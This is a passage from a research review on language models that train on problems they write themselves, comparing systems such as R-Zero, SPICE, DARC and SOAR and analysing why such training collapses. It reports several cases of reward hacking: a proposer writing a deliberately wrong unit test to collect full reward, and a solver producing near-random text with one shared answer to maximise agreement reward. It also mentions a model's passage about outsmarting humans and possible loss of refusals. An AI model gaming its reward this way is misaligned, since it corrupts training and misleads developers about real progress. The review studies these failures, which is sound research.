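| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OctoThinker-3B | OctoThinker-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 | 36.4 |
| Untrained proposer | 44.4 | 51.9 | 27.5 | 37.0 |
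| R-Zero, round 1 | 48.1 | 53.4 | 27.8 | 37.8 |
| R-Zero, round 2 | 48.4 | 53.8 | 28.2 | 38.2 |
| R-Zero, round 3 | 49.1 | 54.7 | 29.3 | 38.5 |

The Qwen models gained 6.5 and 5.5 points, mostly in the first round, and the OctoThinker models gained 2.7 and 2.1. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model also gained 7.5 points on general reasoning tests, although it practiced only on mathematics questions. Its mathematics average then fell to 46.5 in the fourth round. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round. The labels become less accurate with each round, but Huang and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause of the decline.

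R-Zero's questions were nearly as useful as human-labelled ones for the 4-billion-parameter model. The model scored 79.6% on a set of 500 MATH problems after training on R-Zero's questions, compared with 80.8% after training on human data. On OlympiadBench, a harder test, it scored 44.6% and 48.0%, respectively. Training with R-Zero first and human data afterwards gave it an average score 2.35 points higher than training on human data alone did.

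Keeping two separate copies of the model helped. When a single copy filled both roles, performance peaked at 47.3 after the first round and fell to 43.9 by the fourth, and the majority-vote labels were less accurate throughout than with separate copies. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Absolute Zero also uses a single copy for both roles, but its answers don't depend on the model's confidence.

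### Adding a little from outside

In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) give the proposer only a topic, such as algebra word problems. They argue that there is no reason to trust the proposer's answer over the solver's when both come from the same model, so they also use a majority vote of the solver's answers. The proposer earns 1 if some but not all of the answers agree, and 0 if they are all the same or all different. Every question that can produce an update therefore earns the same reward, whatever its difficulty, and the proposer has little reason to move beyond questions that the solver only occasionally gets wrong.

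They trained a 3-billion-parameter model and, as a control, trained another copy that earned rewards only for using the right format:

| Test | Starting model | Format reward only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 55.3% | 60.0% |

Learning the format accounted for about 70% of the gain on equations but less than half of the gain on multiplication. The multiplication practice problems were very similar to the test problems, though, because the prompt had asked for three-digit arithmetic.

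For programming, the proposer writes five unit tests with each problem and receives a reward of 1 if the solver's program passes some but not all of them. Accuracy on 123 Codeforces problems rose from 32.0% to 39.1%. But the proposer can exploit this rule by writing four correct tests and one wrong test, which earns the full reward whenever the solver's program is correct.

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer information that the solver lacks. The proposer writes a question based on a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and takes the answer from the passage, which the solver can't see. Early in training, the proposer used a passage about the scale of the solar system to ask for the diameter of the Moon. Later, it used the same passage to write a question about an alien moon that exactly covers its star during an eclipse. The solver had to work out the distance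 to the star from the sizes of both bodies and the distance to the moon.

The reward is a bell curve that peaks at a solve rate of 0.5. It is more forgiving than R-Zero's rule near the middle, paying 0.82 instead of 0.5 when the solver succeeds a quarter of the time. Liu, Jin and colleagues tested several rewards in this system with Qwen3-4B:

| Proposer's reward | Mathematics | General reasoning |
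|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero's rule | 48.2 | 30.8 |
| 1 for any mix of successes and failures | 48.6 | 31.6 |
| R-Zero's rule | 50.0 | 33.9 |
| Bell curve | 50.6 | 35.0 |

Rewards that peak at a solve rate of 0.5 did better here than the one that favours barely solvable problems. The overall average printed for Absolute Zero's rule, 40.7, is lower than its two columns imply, so the rule probably trails the bell curve's 44.9 by only about three points. The result may not apply to code tasks. A model writing questions from a document can misread it or ask something that makes no sense without it, so a low solve rate is more likely to indicate a bad question than in code tasks, where an interpreter supplies the answer.

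The complete system raised Qwen3-4B's score across 11 benchmarks from 35.8 to 44.9, compared with 39.5 for R-Zero. In a separate test, removing the documents lowered the score from 43.9 to 40.7.

Yu and colleagues' R-Few keeps R-Zero's reward but shows the proposer up to five human-written examples at a time. These come from a random 1% or 5% sample (about 2,300 or 11,600 questions) of a collection of 232,000. The solver also trains on the human questions, with extra weight, so the results can't be attributed entirely to better proposals. With the 5% sample, Qwen3-8B's average over nine benchmarks rose from 49.9 to 56.7, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero and 56.0 for General-Reasoner, a model trained on the full collection. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, R-Few scored 50.7 and General-Reasoner scored 54.3.

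### Fixed difficulty targets

All of these rewards depend on a solver that keeps changing. *DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) argues that this can push the proposer in the wrong direction. Suppose the solver succeeds on 40% of attempts at the proposer's typical question. A reward that peaks at 50% encourages slightly easier questions. But after the solver trains, it would solve the old questions 60% of the time, so the proposer should have made them harder. In their proof, this reversal happens when the solver's improvement is larger than the amount by which the questions were too hard. If the questions are much too hard, the proposer should still make them easier.

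When Fan and colleagues reproduced R-Zero, the difficulty of its questions fluctuated between rounds. Round 4's questions were easier than round 3's for every solver they tested, and round 5's were harder again.

Their alternative is to train the proposer first, against a solver that doesn't change. The proposer receives a document and a target solve rate $\tau$ of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and earns

$$r = 1 - |p - \tau|$$

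if a judge model decides that the question is based on the document, and −1 otherwise. After this training, the proposer writes a complete set of questions, and the solver works through them from easy to hard. The labels are majority votes by a copy of the solver that can read the document.

This rule still rewards impossible questions. With a target of 0.2, a question that the solver never answers correctly gets a reward of 0.8, the same as one it answers correctly 40% of the time. The targets also refer to the original solver, so a question written to be hard may no longer be hard by the time the improved solver reaches it. However, the proposer did learn a consistent scale of difficulty, since several solvers all found the easy questions easiest and the hard ones hardest. Questions written by a 4-billion-parameter proposer also raised an 8-billion-parameter solver's mathematics average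 from 63.3 to 70.9.

DARC uses 20,000 documents, and the text itself accounts for much of the improvement in Qwen3-4B. Training the model only to predict the words of these documents raised its mathematics average from 53.1 to 62.9, while DARC raised it to 66.7. For Qwen3-8B, training on the plain text added only 2.2 points, while DARC added 7.8.

### Comparing the systems

Fan and colleagues compared most of these systems on nine benchmarks. They took most of the other systems' scores from Yu and colleagues and ran SPICE themselves. The table adds R-Few's 5% result.

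| System | Main outside information | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | None beyond the prompt | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | 20,000 documents | 50.2 | 53.9 |
| R-Few (5%) | About 11,600 human questions | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| DARC | 20,000 documents and a judge model | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 human questions | 54.3 | 56.0 |

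Systems with documents or human questions generally did better. The ranking is uncertain because SPICE's original results on these benchmarks work out at 51.4 and 55.4, which would reduce DARC's lead to about one point. Absolute Zero is also at a disadvantage because it practises on code, and none of the nine benchmarks tests programming.

The measured gains depend on how researchers test the model before training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the untrained Qwen3-4B scores 72.6% in this comparison but 87.8% in Huang and colleagues' tests. That difference alone changes the nine-benchmark average by 1.7 points. It probably comes from how each test prompts the model or extracts its answers. If so, some of the reported improvement is only better formatting.

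### How much does training the proposer add?

A solver can improve by practising on new problems even if nobody rewards the proposer for writing them well. Several studies checked this by leaving the proposer untrained:

| System and model | Starting model | Untrained proposer | Trained proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B (one round) | 42.6 | 44.4 | 48.1 |
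| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B (one round) | 49.2 | 51.9 | 53.4 |
| DARC, Qwen3-4B | 41.9 | 50.9 | 52.2 |

Training the proposer helped each time, but in three of the four rows most of the gain came without it. In Absolute Zero, training the proposer accounted for 1.4 of the 7.0 points gained. Showing the proposer its earlier problems and asking for something different mattered more, since removing those examples lowered the score by 3.0 points. However, the untrained proposer in Absolute Zero still changed as the solver learned, because the two shared the same weights.

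SPICE provides better evidence for training the proposer. Qwen3-4B scored 44.9 when it learned to write its own questions, but 43.0 when Liu, Jin and colleagues replaced the proposer with a fixed model of 32 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B scored 48.7 and 45.6, respectively. A small proposer that adapts to its solver can apparently be more useful than a much stronger fixed one.

Most of these runs were short, and training the proposer should matter more in longer ones. But Bailey and colleagues found that a proposer rewarded only for the solver's results starts to write worse problems in longer runs.

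## How does training on self-written problems go wrong?

Training on self-written problems often helps for a few rounds and then undoes the gains. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model's average mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. The cause can be wrong answers, problems with no definite answer, or a proposer that keeps writing the same problem in different words. Training could also change how the model behaves on unrelated tasks, though there is much less evidence about that.

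### Wrong answers that most rollouts share

To check R-Zero's majority-vote labels, its developers took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct.

| Questions from | Labels correct | Solver after round 1 | Solver after round 2 | Solver after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 79% | 59.0% | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| Round 2 | 69% | 53.0% | 51.5% | 53.5% |
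| Round 3 | 63% | 47.0% | 45.0% | 50.5% |

The last version of the solver did best on all three sets, so the solver didn't get worse at mathematics during these rounds. The labels got worse because the proposer moved on to harder questions, where the majority answer is more often wrong. GPT-4o presumably makes more mistakes on harder questions too, so the true decline in label accuracy may be smaller.

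*AERO* (2026) reports a steeper decline with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. By the fifth round, only 35% of majority-vote labels were correct. The paper's proposed labelling method remained much more accurate than majority voting, but its accuracy also fell. In contrast, *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that labels on a fixed pool of unlabelled problems became more accurate over three rounds. That fits the explanation above, because the problems in a fixed pool can't get harder as the solver improves.

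A wrong label can also destroy knowledge the solver already had. Suppose that half of its rollouts end in 12, 30% in 18 and 20% in 24, and that 18 is correct. Before training, eight rollouts include 18 at least once 94% of the time. But the vote rewards 12, so training makes 12 more common and the next vote more lopsided. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the model's likeliest answer towards 1, even if that answer is wrong. The solver would then almost never produce 18.

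In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) studied this without a proposer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on human-written problems with the answers hidden, and rewarded each of 32 rollouts for agreeing with the majority. On MATH and old AIME problems, the best results roughly matched training with the true answers. On DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy on separate tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy eventually reached by training with the true answers, and then collapsed.

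The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed. The model now wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Because all its rollouts agreed, it earned the maximum reward. The same thing happened on MATH when training continued for more than two passes through the data. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* also reports failures in long majority-vote training, except for a small math-specialized model trained on MATH. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unsettled when training without outside labels works.

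Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse:

- **Stopping early.** A labelled sample of 1% of the problems was enough to identify a good stopping point.
- **Fixing the labels.** The original model voted on every problem once, before training. This kept training stable and worked about as well as updating the labels.
- **Using easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO held up for three passes and did about as well as training on all of DAPO with true answers.

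The last two are awkward to combine with a proposer. The original model can vote on new problems, but its votes become less reliable as the problems get harder, and the proposer is meant to make them harder. A constant supply of new problems may itself be a risk. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on 30 AIME problems, accuracy did not collapse. They suspect that the model quickly settled on an answer to each problem, which left nothing to update, whereas new problems keep pushing it towards giving the same answer to every problem.

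Another option is to replace the vote with a judge, a model that scores each response. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) found in *J-Zero* that a fixed judge stopped helping after about three rounds. When they retrained the judge each round, the solver kept improving through all ten rounds. It finished 1.7 points ahead of the solver trained with a fixed judge on tasks with checkable answers, and 4.4 points ahead on open-ended tasks.

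To avoid training the judge on its own opinions, the researchers used pairs of responses in which one was expected to be better because of how the system produced it. Some pairs matched the solver's answer with the proposer's answer to the same question. Others matched an answer assembled from solved sub-questions with one written in a single attempt. The assembled answer was supposed to be better, but Claude Opus 4.8 preferred it in only 21% of comparisons in the first round. That share later rose to between 70% and 80%. The system also had a head start, because its judge was an existing model that other developers had already trained to score responses.

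### Problems with no definite answer

Running a program doesn't always produce a reliable label, because some programs crash and others print something different each time. For example, a Python program that prints a set of words may list them in a different order on each run. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such programs enter the training pool.

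One study used Qwen3-4B-Base as both proposer and solver, with Absolute Zero's task of predicting a Python program's output. A gate let a problem into the pool only if the program ran and gave the same output twice. When the gate was off, any problem in a readable format could enter.

Pu and colleagues rewarded the solver in one of two ways. Either the interpreter checked each answer against the real output, or each of 16 rollouts received a reward equal to the fraction of the group that gave the same answer. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's accuracy, measured against either the real output or the output the proposer had predicted.

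They repeated the experiment in a toy language with 15 operations, such as addition and taking the larger of two numbers. Every valid expression in this language has exactly one result, a whole number. The model started with an accuracy of about 0.14 on the Python task and 0.53 on the toy task. Pu and colleagues tested seven of the eight possible combinations:

| Gate | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward based on | Python | Toy language |
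|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Interpreter | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | Real output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Its own prediction | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Interpreter | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Interpreter | Its own prediction | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | Real output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Agreement | Its own prediction | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every run with the gate succeeded and every run without it collapsed, regardless of the rewards. The models trained with the gate also got better at predicting inputs and writing code, while those trained without it got worse at both.

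The agreement reward lets bad problems earn high reward and so strongly influence training. Suppose that eight of 16 rollouts find the right answer to a clear problem and the other eight each make a different mistake. The correct rollouts earn 8/16 each and the others 1/16, so training favours the correct answer. On an ambiguous problem, careful reasoning doesn't lead to any particular answer, so the rollouts give many different ones. If three of them happen to give the same stock reply, they earn 3/16 each, the most in the group, and training makes that reply more common. Once all 16 rollouts give it, each earns 1. After about 200 steps in the ungated Python runs, the solver was earning nearly full reward with almost no correct answers.

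The solvers graded by the interpreter failed for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer filled the pool with programs whose output depended on random ordering, how the computer displays decimals, or side effects. The stored answer was only one of several possible outputs, so a solver could reason correctly and still be marked wrong. The toy language doesn't allow such programs, so these solvers didn't fail there without a gate, but they didn't clearly learn anything either. Each toy score comes from 150 test problems and has a margin of error of about eight points, so 0.50 and 0.58 are hard to distinguish from the starting 0.53. Even the gated runs, at 0.60 to 0.63, are close to the edge of that margin.

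In Python, a solver that learned from agreement without a gate collapsed sooner when the proposer was better informed, meaning that the proposer's reward used the real output. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that such a proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver reaches a false consensus more easily. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that agreement is easiest on ambiguous programs, and they did not vary the two kinds of program separately. In the toy language, the solver was also less damaged in the end with the better-informed proposer, at 0.38 against 0.18. The paradox may only be a difference between two runs.

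Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more than the reward. Their evidence for the gate is strong, but they tested few rewards. They give the proposer the highest reward for problems that the solver never solves, whereas Absolute Zero gives no reward for those. A reward that excluded unsolved problems might have worked better without a gate.

The gate also depends on the interpreter, so even the runs that learned from agreement had outside help. A mathematics question in words can't be run twice to check whether it has a definite answer. R-Zero's gate, which is based on how many rollouts agree, would at least exclude questions that always get the same stock reply. Removing that gate lowered the average score from 49.1 to 47.4 in mathematics and from 31.2 to 26.7 in general reasoning.

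### A gate that leaks

Pu and colleagues also tested a gate that admitted every valid program and a fixed percentage of invalid ones (the leak rate). In these runs, the solver learned from agreement and the proposer relied on its own predictions.

With a leak rate of 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy on training problems grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy on predicting outputs hardly changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, then fell to 0.004 at 40%. The test score alone would have given little warning, though the problem was visible in the training data from the start.

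The collapse was almost invisible in an average over several kinds of test. At a leak rate of 40%, the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, even though the model could no longer do the task it was practising. The average included easier problems and other kinds of task, on which the model still did reasonably well. Comparing it with the strict gate's average of 0.619 would have revealed the damage, but a developer with only one run could not make that comparison.

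The share of bad problems in the pool depends on both the leak rate and the share of proposals that are invalid. With a 40% leak, about 29% of the admitted problems are bad if half of the proposals are invalid, and 78% are bad if 90% are invalid. A proposer that drifts towards invalid programs therefore makes the same leak more harmful. Pu and colleagues blame this kind of feedback for the collapse, since studies with fixed sets of problems have found that training can tolerate a fair amount of noise.

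Opening the gate later didn't help. One run used a strict gate for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. It kept up with the strict version until step 400, but by step 500 its accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strict version. A 5% leak from the beginning had done almost no harm to test accuracy, so part of this drop may be variation between runs.

### Running out of usable problems

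A strict gate prevents collapse, but it doesn't keep the solver learning. The best Python run improved quickly for about 160 steps, while the proposer was still supplying new problems. It then improved slowly by reusing stored problems until about step 440, when it stopped improving.

Late in the strictly gated run of the leak experiment, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool, or roughly one of the 128 candidates the proposer wrote at each step. Most proposals were the wrong difficulty for the solver. The validity check was a smaller obstacle, since leak rates of up to 20% left the share entering the pool about the same. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside problems, but they didn't test this.

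### The same problem in different words

R-Zero's penalty for shared wording doesn't make the proposer vary the mathematics. Yu and colleagues measured the diversity of R-Zero's questions by how many different pairs of neighbouring words they contained. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It recovered only because the questions became far longer, and longer texts contain more word pairs. The questions also became harder to answer, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to their length. Bailey and colleagues' proposer similarly drifted towards needlessly complex theorems. In R-Few, where the proposer sees a few human-written questions, both length and diversity stayed stable.

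Li and colleagues looked for repetition that R-Zero's repetition penalty misses. For each new question, they found the three most similar questions from earlier rounds and asked GPT-4o whether any was essentially the same. The share of repeats rose from 71% to 84% over the run, while the penalty fell.

The R-Diverse system compares how questions are solved instead of how they are worded. A programming model turns each question into a short Python function with neutral variable names. A question about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits then looks much like one about cars and their wheels. Another model converts the functions into lists of numbers that can be compared. The proposer loses reward if its question is too close to any single earlier question or to the earlier questions on average. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data, so it doesn't forget them.

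R-Diverse reduced the share of repeats from 59% to 53% over the run. That is still more than half, but the solver kept improving:

| Mathematics average | Start | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, R-Zero | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, R-Diverse | 42.6 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Zero | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Diverse | 49.2 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

The two systems were close after three rounds, and most of the difference came from R-Zero's later decline. Remembering earlier questions mattered most. The smaller model's final score was 49.6 without it and 50.5 without the comparison of methods.

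Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, measured variety with a map of mathematics. He converted the MATH training problems into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning and grouped them into 128 clusters. The untrained model's questions fell into 89 of these clusters, but R-Zero's fell into only 65. One cluster held 951 R-Zero questions, nearly 50 times the average, and almost all of them were about dividing polynomials. One asked for the smallest positive $n$ such that

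$$x^n + x^{n-1} + \dots + x + 1$$

is divisible by $x^3 + x^2 + x + 1$. The answer is 3, because the two polynomials are then identical. Replacing the second polynomial with $x^4 + x^3 + x^2 + x + 1$ would change the answer to 4 and teach the solver nothing new.

Mishra's system, Prism, gives the proposer a bonus for questions in neglected clusters. A question in an empty cluster earns six times the basic reward, one in an average cluster about 2.8 times, and one in a very crowded cluster hardly more than the basic amount. The bonus applies only if 50% to 90% of the solver's rollouts agree on an answer. Prism also makes a new proposer from the latest solver each round, to remove tendencies the old proposer had developed.

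Prism's questions covered 107 clusters, and its solver averaged 52.5 over seven benchmarks, compared with 49.9 for R-Zero. The improvement in variety is clearer than that in the solver. On the 500-problem MATH test, Prism scored 81.0% and R-Zero 79.6%, a difference of seven problems. With a much smaller or larger bonus, Prism did worse than R-Zero. Mishra says the R-Zero scores come from a new run under the same conditions, but all seven match R-Zero's published scores to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely in a new run. He also acknowledges that he used the same map of clusters to train the proposer and to measure its variety.

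Neither repetition nor the way R-Zero scores answers is likely to be the whole cause of its decline, because fixing either one seems to postpone it. R-Diverse addressed repetition but kept majority-vote labels, and it still improved for five rounds. Chu and colleagues kept R-Zero's wording-based penalty, changed how the system scores answers, and got ten rounds of improvement. The two problems may also reinforce each other, because a proposer that has found one kind of question with confidently wrong answers has an incentive to write more of them.

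### Effects on the model's other behaviour

A model that collapses in mathematics may keep its other abilities. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tested models on programming and general knowledge before and after such a collapse. Majority-vote training left these scores about the same, apparently because the model still reasoned fairly normally and only inserted a wrong answer that its attempts agreed on at the end. Shafayat and colleagues instead saw nearly random text, so the damage isn't always this limited. Rewarding a model for confidence, another way to train without labels, concentrated its probabilities on a few tokens and affected the other tasks differently.

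A model could also become less safe while its accuracy improves. Rewarding correct answers does nothing to preserve a habit of refusing harmful requests, and when a model writes its own problems, no person chooses what it trains on. The passage about outsmarting humans from Zhao and colleagues' Llama model is a reason to check for this, but it doesn't show whether the training caused such text.

The experiments on collapse can't show how large or general any weakening of refusals is. Pu, Li, Mishra, Yu and their colleagues measured accuracy, and Chu and colleagues also measured the quality of open-ended answers, but none of them tested whether the model still refused harmful requests. Nearly all their solvers were also base models, which have had little or no training to refuse such requests and so have little of that behaviour to lose. A proper test would compare a safety-trained assistant's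 refusals before and after training on self-written problems. It would also need a second copy trained on human-written problems, because ordinary RLVR might weaken refusals just as much.

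## Does it help to aim the generator at real unsolved problems?

Aiming the generator at real problems helps small models solve them, but the gains so far are modest and take a lot of computing. The usual approach is to collect problems that the solver fails, called targets, and tie the proposer's output to them. A reward based on difficulty alone doesn't favor useful problems over useless ones with the same solve rate.

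The proposer can learn about the targets through its reward or its prompt. SOAR (January 2026) never shows its proposer the targets but rewards it more when the solver gets better at them. Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS, April 2026) puts an unsolved target in the prompt and adds a judge that scores how relevant and clear each new problem is.

### Rewarding measured progress

The most direct way to find out if a problem is useful is to train the solver on it and measure the improvement. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) did this in simple control tasks, where a teacher program learned to choose sub-tasks for a student program and earned rewards for the student's relative improvement. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to writing problems.

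In the SOAR system, the proposer and solver both start as copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The researchers sampled 128 attempts at each problem in three collections and kept the problems that the model never solved. This left 719 of 5,000 problems from MATH, 1,428 of 4,768 from the HARP competition collection, and 316 of 674 from OlympiadBench. They used half of each set for training and half for testing.

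SOAR has two loops, one inside the other. Each step of the outer loop, which trains the proposer, works like this:

1. The proposer receives the same prompt every time, with no example problems, and writes 256 problems with answers. A filter checks only their format. The program then splits them into four sets of 64.
2. Four copies of the current solver train on each set for ten steps. This is the inner loop.
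3. Each copy attempts 64 targets from the training half. The reward for a set is the average gain in accuracy over the solver before those ten steps, and every problem in the set receives that same reward.
4. The program updates the proposer and normally discards the trained copies.

For set $k$, the reward is

$$R_k = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\left[\text{Acc}(\theta'_{k,j}) - \text{Acc}(\theta)\right]$$

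where $\theta$ is the current solver and $\theta'_{k,j}$ is the $j$-th copy after training on the set.

If the average reward over three steps exceeds 0.01, a copy trained on the best set becomes the new solver, and the proposer then has to find problems that help this better solver. A gain of 0.01 on 64 targets is less than one extra problem solved, so the proposer is learning from a very weak signal. The runs lasted up to 200 outer steps and replaced the solver at most four times. The sets used to train these replacements contain 128 to 256 problems in total.

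### Results on problems the solver had always failed

Sundaram and colleagues tested these problems by training a fresh copy of Llama on them together with the hard training problems. They compared it with copies trained on the hard problems alone, or on the hard problems plus easier ones from other sources. One such source was a proposer trained with essentially the same difficulty reward as Absolute Zero. The table gives pass@32 on the hard problems in the test half.

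| Training problems | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Hard problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| Hard problems only, four times the rollouts | 12.4% | – | – |
| Hard, plus problems from the difficulty-reward proposer | 14.1% | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| Hard, plus SOAR's problems | 18.9% | 12.3% | 12.0% |
| Hard, plus 128 human-written MATH problems | 21.8% | 11.9% | 14.6% |
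| Hard, plus 6,750 human-written MATH problems | 22.0% | 16.2% | 13.1% |

The untrained model solves some of these problems because 128 failures don't prove that a solve rate is zero. A problem with a solve rate of 0.5% has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts, and its pass@32 is 15%.

On MATH, training with SOAR's problems scored 9.3 points higher than direct training alone, while quadrupling the rollouts added 2.8 points. Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 5.3 points for SOAR and 7.4 for the extra rollouts. The solver's pass@1 rose from 0.5% to 1.7%, so it still failed almost every attempt at the hard problems.

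The OlympiadBench result tests transfer, because SOAR's proposer had trained only with targets from other collections. The 12.0% comes from problems generated with HARP targets. Problems generated with MATH targets gave 10.6%, closer to the 9.1% for the difficulty reward.

The last two rows of the table compare SOAR's problems with human-written ones. Training on 128 random MATH problems helped more than training on SOAR's problems on two of the three tests and about as much on HARP. On HARP, SOAR's problems helped more than 128 random problems from HARP itself, which gave a score of only 8.7%. SOAR can therefore replace a small set of ordinary practice problems, but these are already plentiful in school and competition mathematics. It would be more valuable in a field where people have hard problems and no easier ones.

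Training the proposer seems to have made good results more reliable but no better. Some solvers that practised on problems from an untrained proposer did as well as those that practised on problems from a trained one, but others did much worse. The trained proposer was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems itself, which suggests that writing useful practice problems and solving hard ones are separate abilities.

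### Varied problems with wrong answers

Training on the difficulty reward made the proposer's questions less varied. Sundaram and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a collection contains. In sets of 128 questions, the untrained proposer scored 34.9, SOAR's trained proposers scored 32.0 and 34.7, and the proposers trained on difficulty scored 10.8. The paper gives two different scores, 28.3 and 31.8, for the problems that led to a new solver. One of the three difficulty-trained proposers wrote problems that helped solvers little or not at all on any of the hard sets.

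SOAR's useful problems were often wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged samples from each source:

| Source of problems | Well-posed | Fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained proposer | 53.6% | 23.2% |
| Proposer trained on difficulty | 63.5% | 55.5% |
| SOAR's trained proposer | 70.0% | 36.5% |
| SOAR's problems that led to a new solver | 64.6% | 32.8% |

Sundaram and colleagues conclude that when a solver is stuck, a problem's structure matters more than whether its answer is correct. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correctness, because the set with the most correct answers also had the least variety. A direct test would be to correct SOAR's answers and train on the same problems again.

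Wrong answers might do little harm here. If no rollout reaches the wrong stored answer, every rollout fails, and the problem has no effect on the solver apart from a small reward for formatting. In the MATH experiment, the solver also trained on SOAR's problems alone for only 64 steps before moving to real ones with correct answers. Correct answers to a third of the problems may be enough for a short warm-up, but relying on this in a long run would be risky.

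### A cheaper estimate of progress

A SOAR run used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, while training one solver for evaluation took about 96 GPU-hours. The control with four times the rollouts therefore used much less computing than SOAR. Training longer on the hard problems alone wouldn't have closed the accuracy gap, because accuracy eventually fell.

*CompassPlay* (2026) estimates progress without the trial training runs. For each new problem with a verified solution, it calculates the direction in which learning that solution would push the solver's weights. It does the same for a reference set of real problems and rewards the proposer for how closely the two directions agree:

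$$r = \cos(g_{\text{new}}, g_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g_{\text{new}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

Each $g$ is a gradient, the list of changes to the weights that would most quickly alter the solver's error. If the gradients point the same way, a small step on the new problem should also reduce the error on the reference problems. Each problem gets its own score, whereas SOAR gives one score to each group of 64 problems.

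The researchers tested this in Absolute Zero's coding setup with a 7-billion-parameter model and 32 MATH problems as the reference. Averaged over three runs, their method scored 58.4% on coding and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% for Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. Calculating the gradients slows each step, and the lead shrank to 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics when both methods were stopped at about 69 GPU-hours.

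They also rebuilt SOAR in this setup. The run took 109 GPU-hours and lowered the model's accuracy from 46.6% to 42.2% on coding and from 40.5% to 33.2% on mathematics. This is weak evidence against SOAR, because they ran it once, for 20 outer steps, with five changes to the original recipe. The run does show that SOAR's reward is hard to transfer to a different setup. At each step, the 256 new problems received only two to four distinct reward values, which gave the proposer little to learn from.

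### Showing the proposer an unsolved theorem

In SGS, Bailey and colleagues try to prove as many of 3,323 Lean theorems as possible. Software translated the theorems from human-written problems, mostly at school and undergraduate level, and the researchers filtered out many easy or false ones. The solver, the proposer and a third role called the guide all start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that specializes in Lean proofs.

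In each round, the proposer writes one simpler, related theorem for each target that the solver has not yet proved. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs. The solver then trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems it proved in at most half of its attempts.

The guide compares each new theorem with its target. It rates relevance $r$ from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion $c$ from 0 to 4, and sets $d$ to 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions and to 0 otherwise. With solve rate $s$, the proposer's reward before rescaling is

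$$R = (1-s)\,\max\left(0,\; r + (2-c) + (1-d)\right)$$

The reward is zero if the solver never proves the theorem, if the solve rate is among the highest 30% in the batch, or if $c$ is 3 or 4. For example, if the solver proves a theorem in two of eight attempts, and the theorem has a relevance of 4, a simple conclusion and no unnecessary assumptions, the reward is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. If the conclusion were instead a messy combination of unrelated clauses, the reward would be zero.

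The main run lasted more than 230 rounds and produced over 6 billion tokens. Bailey and colleagues compared it with the best of three reinforcement-learning methods, whose learning rates they had tuned on the same theorems. They counted a theorem as solved if the model had proved it at least once during the run, and fitted a curve to the solved share after $C$ generations:

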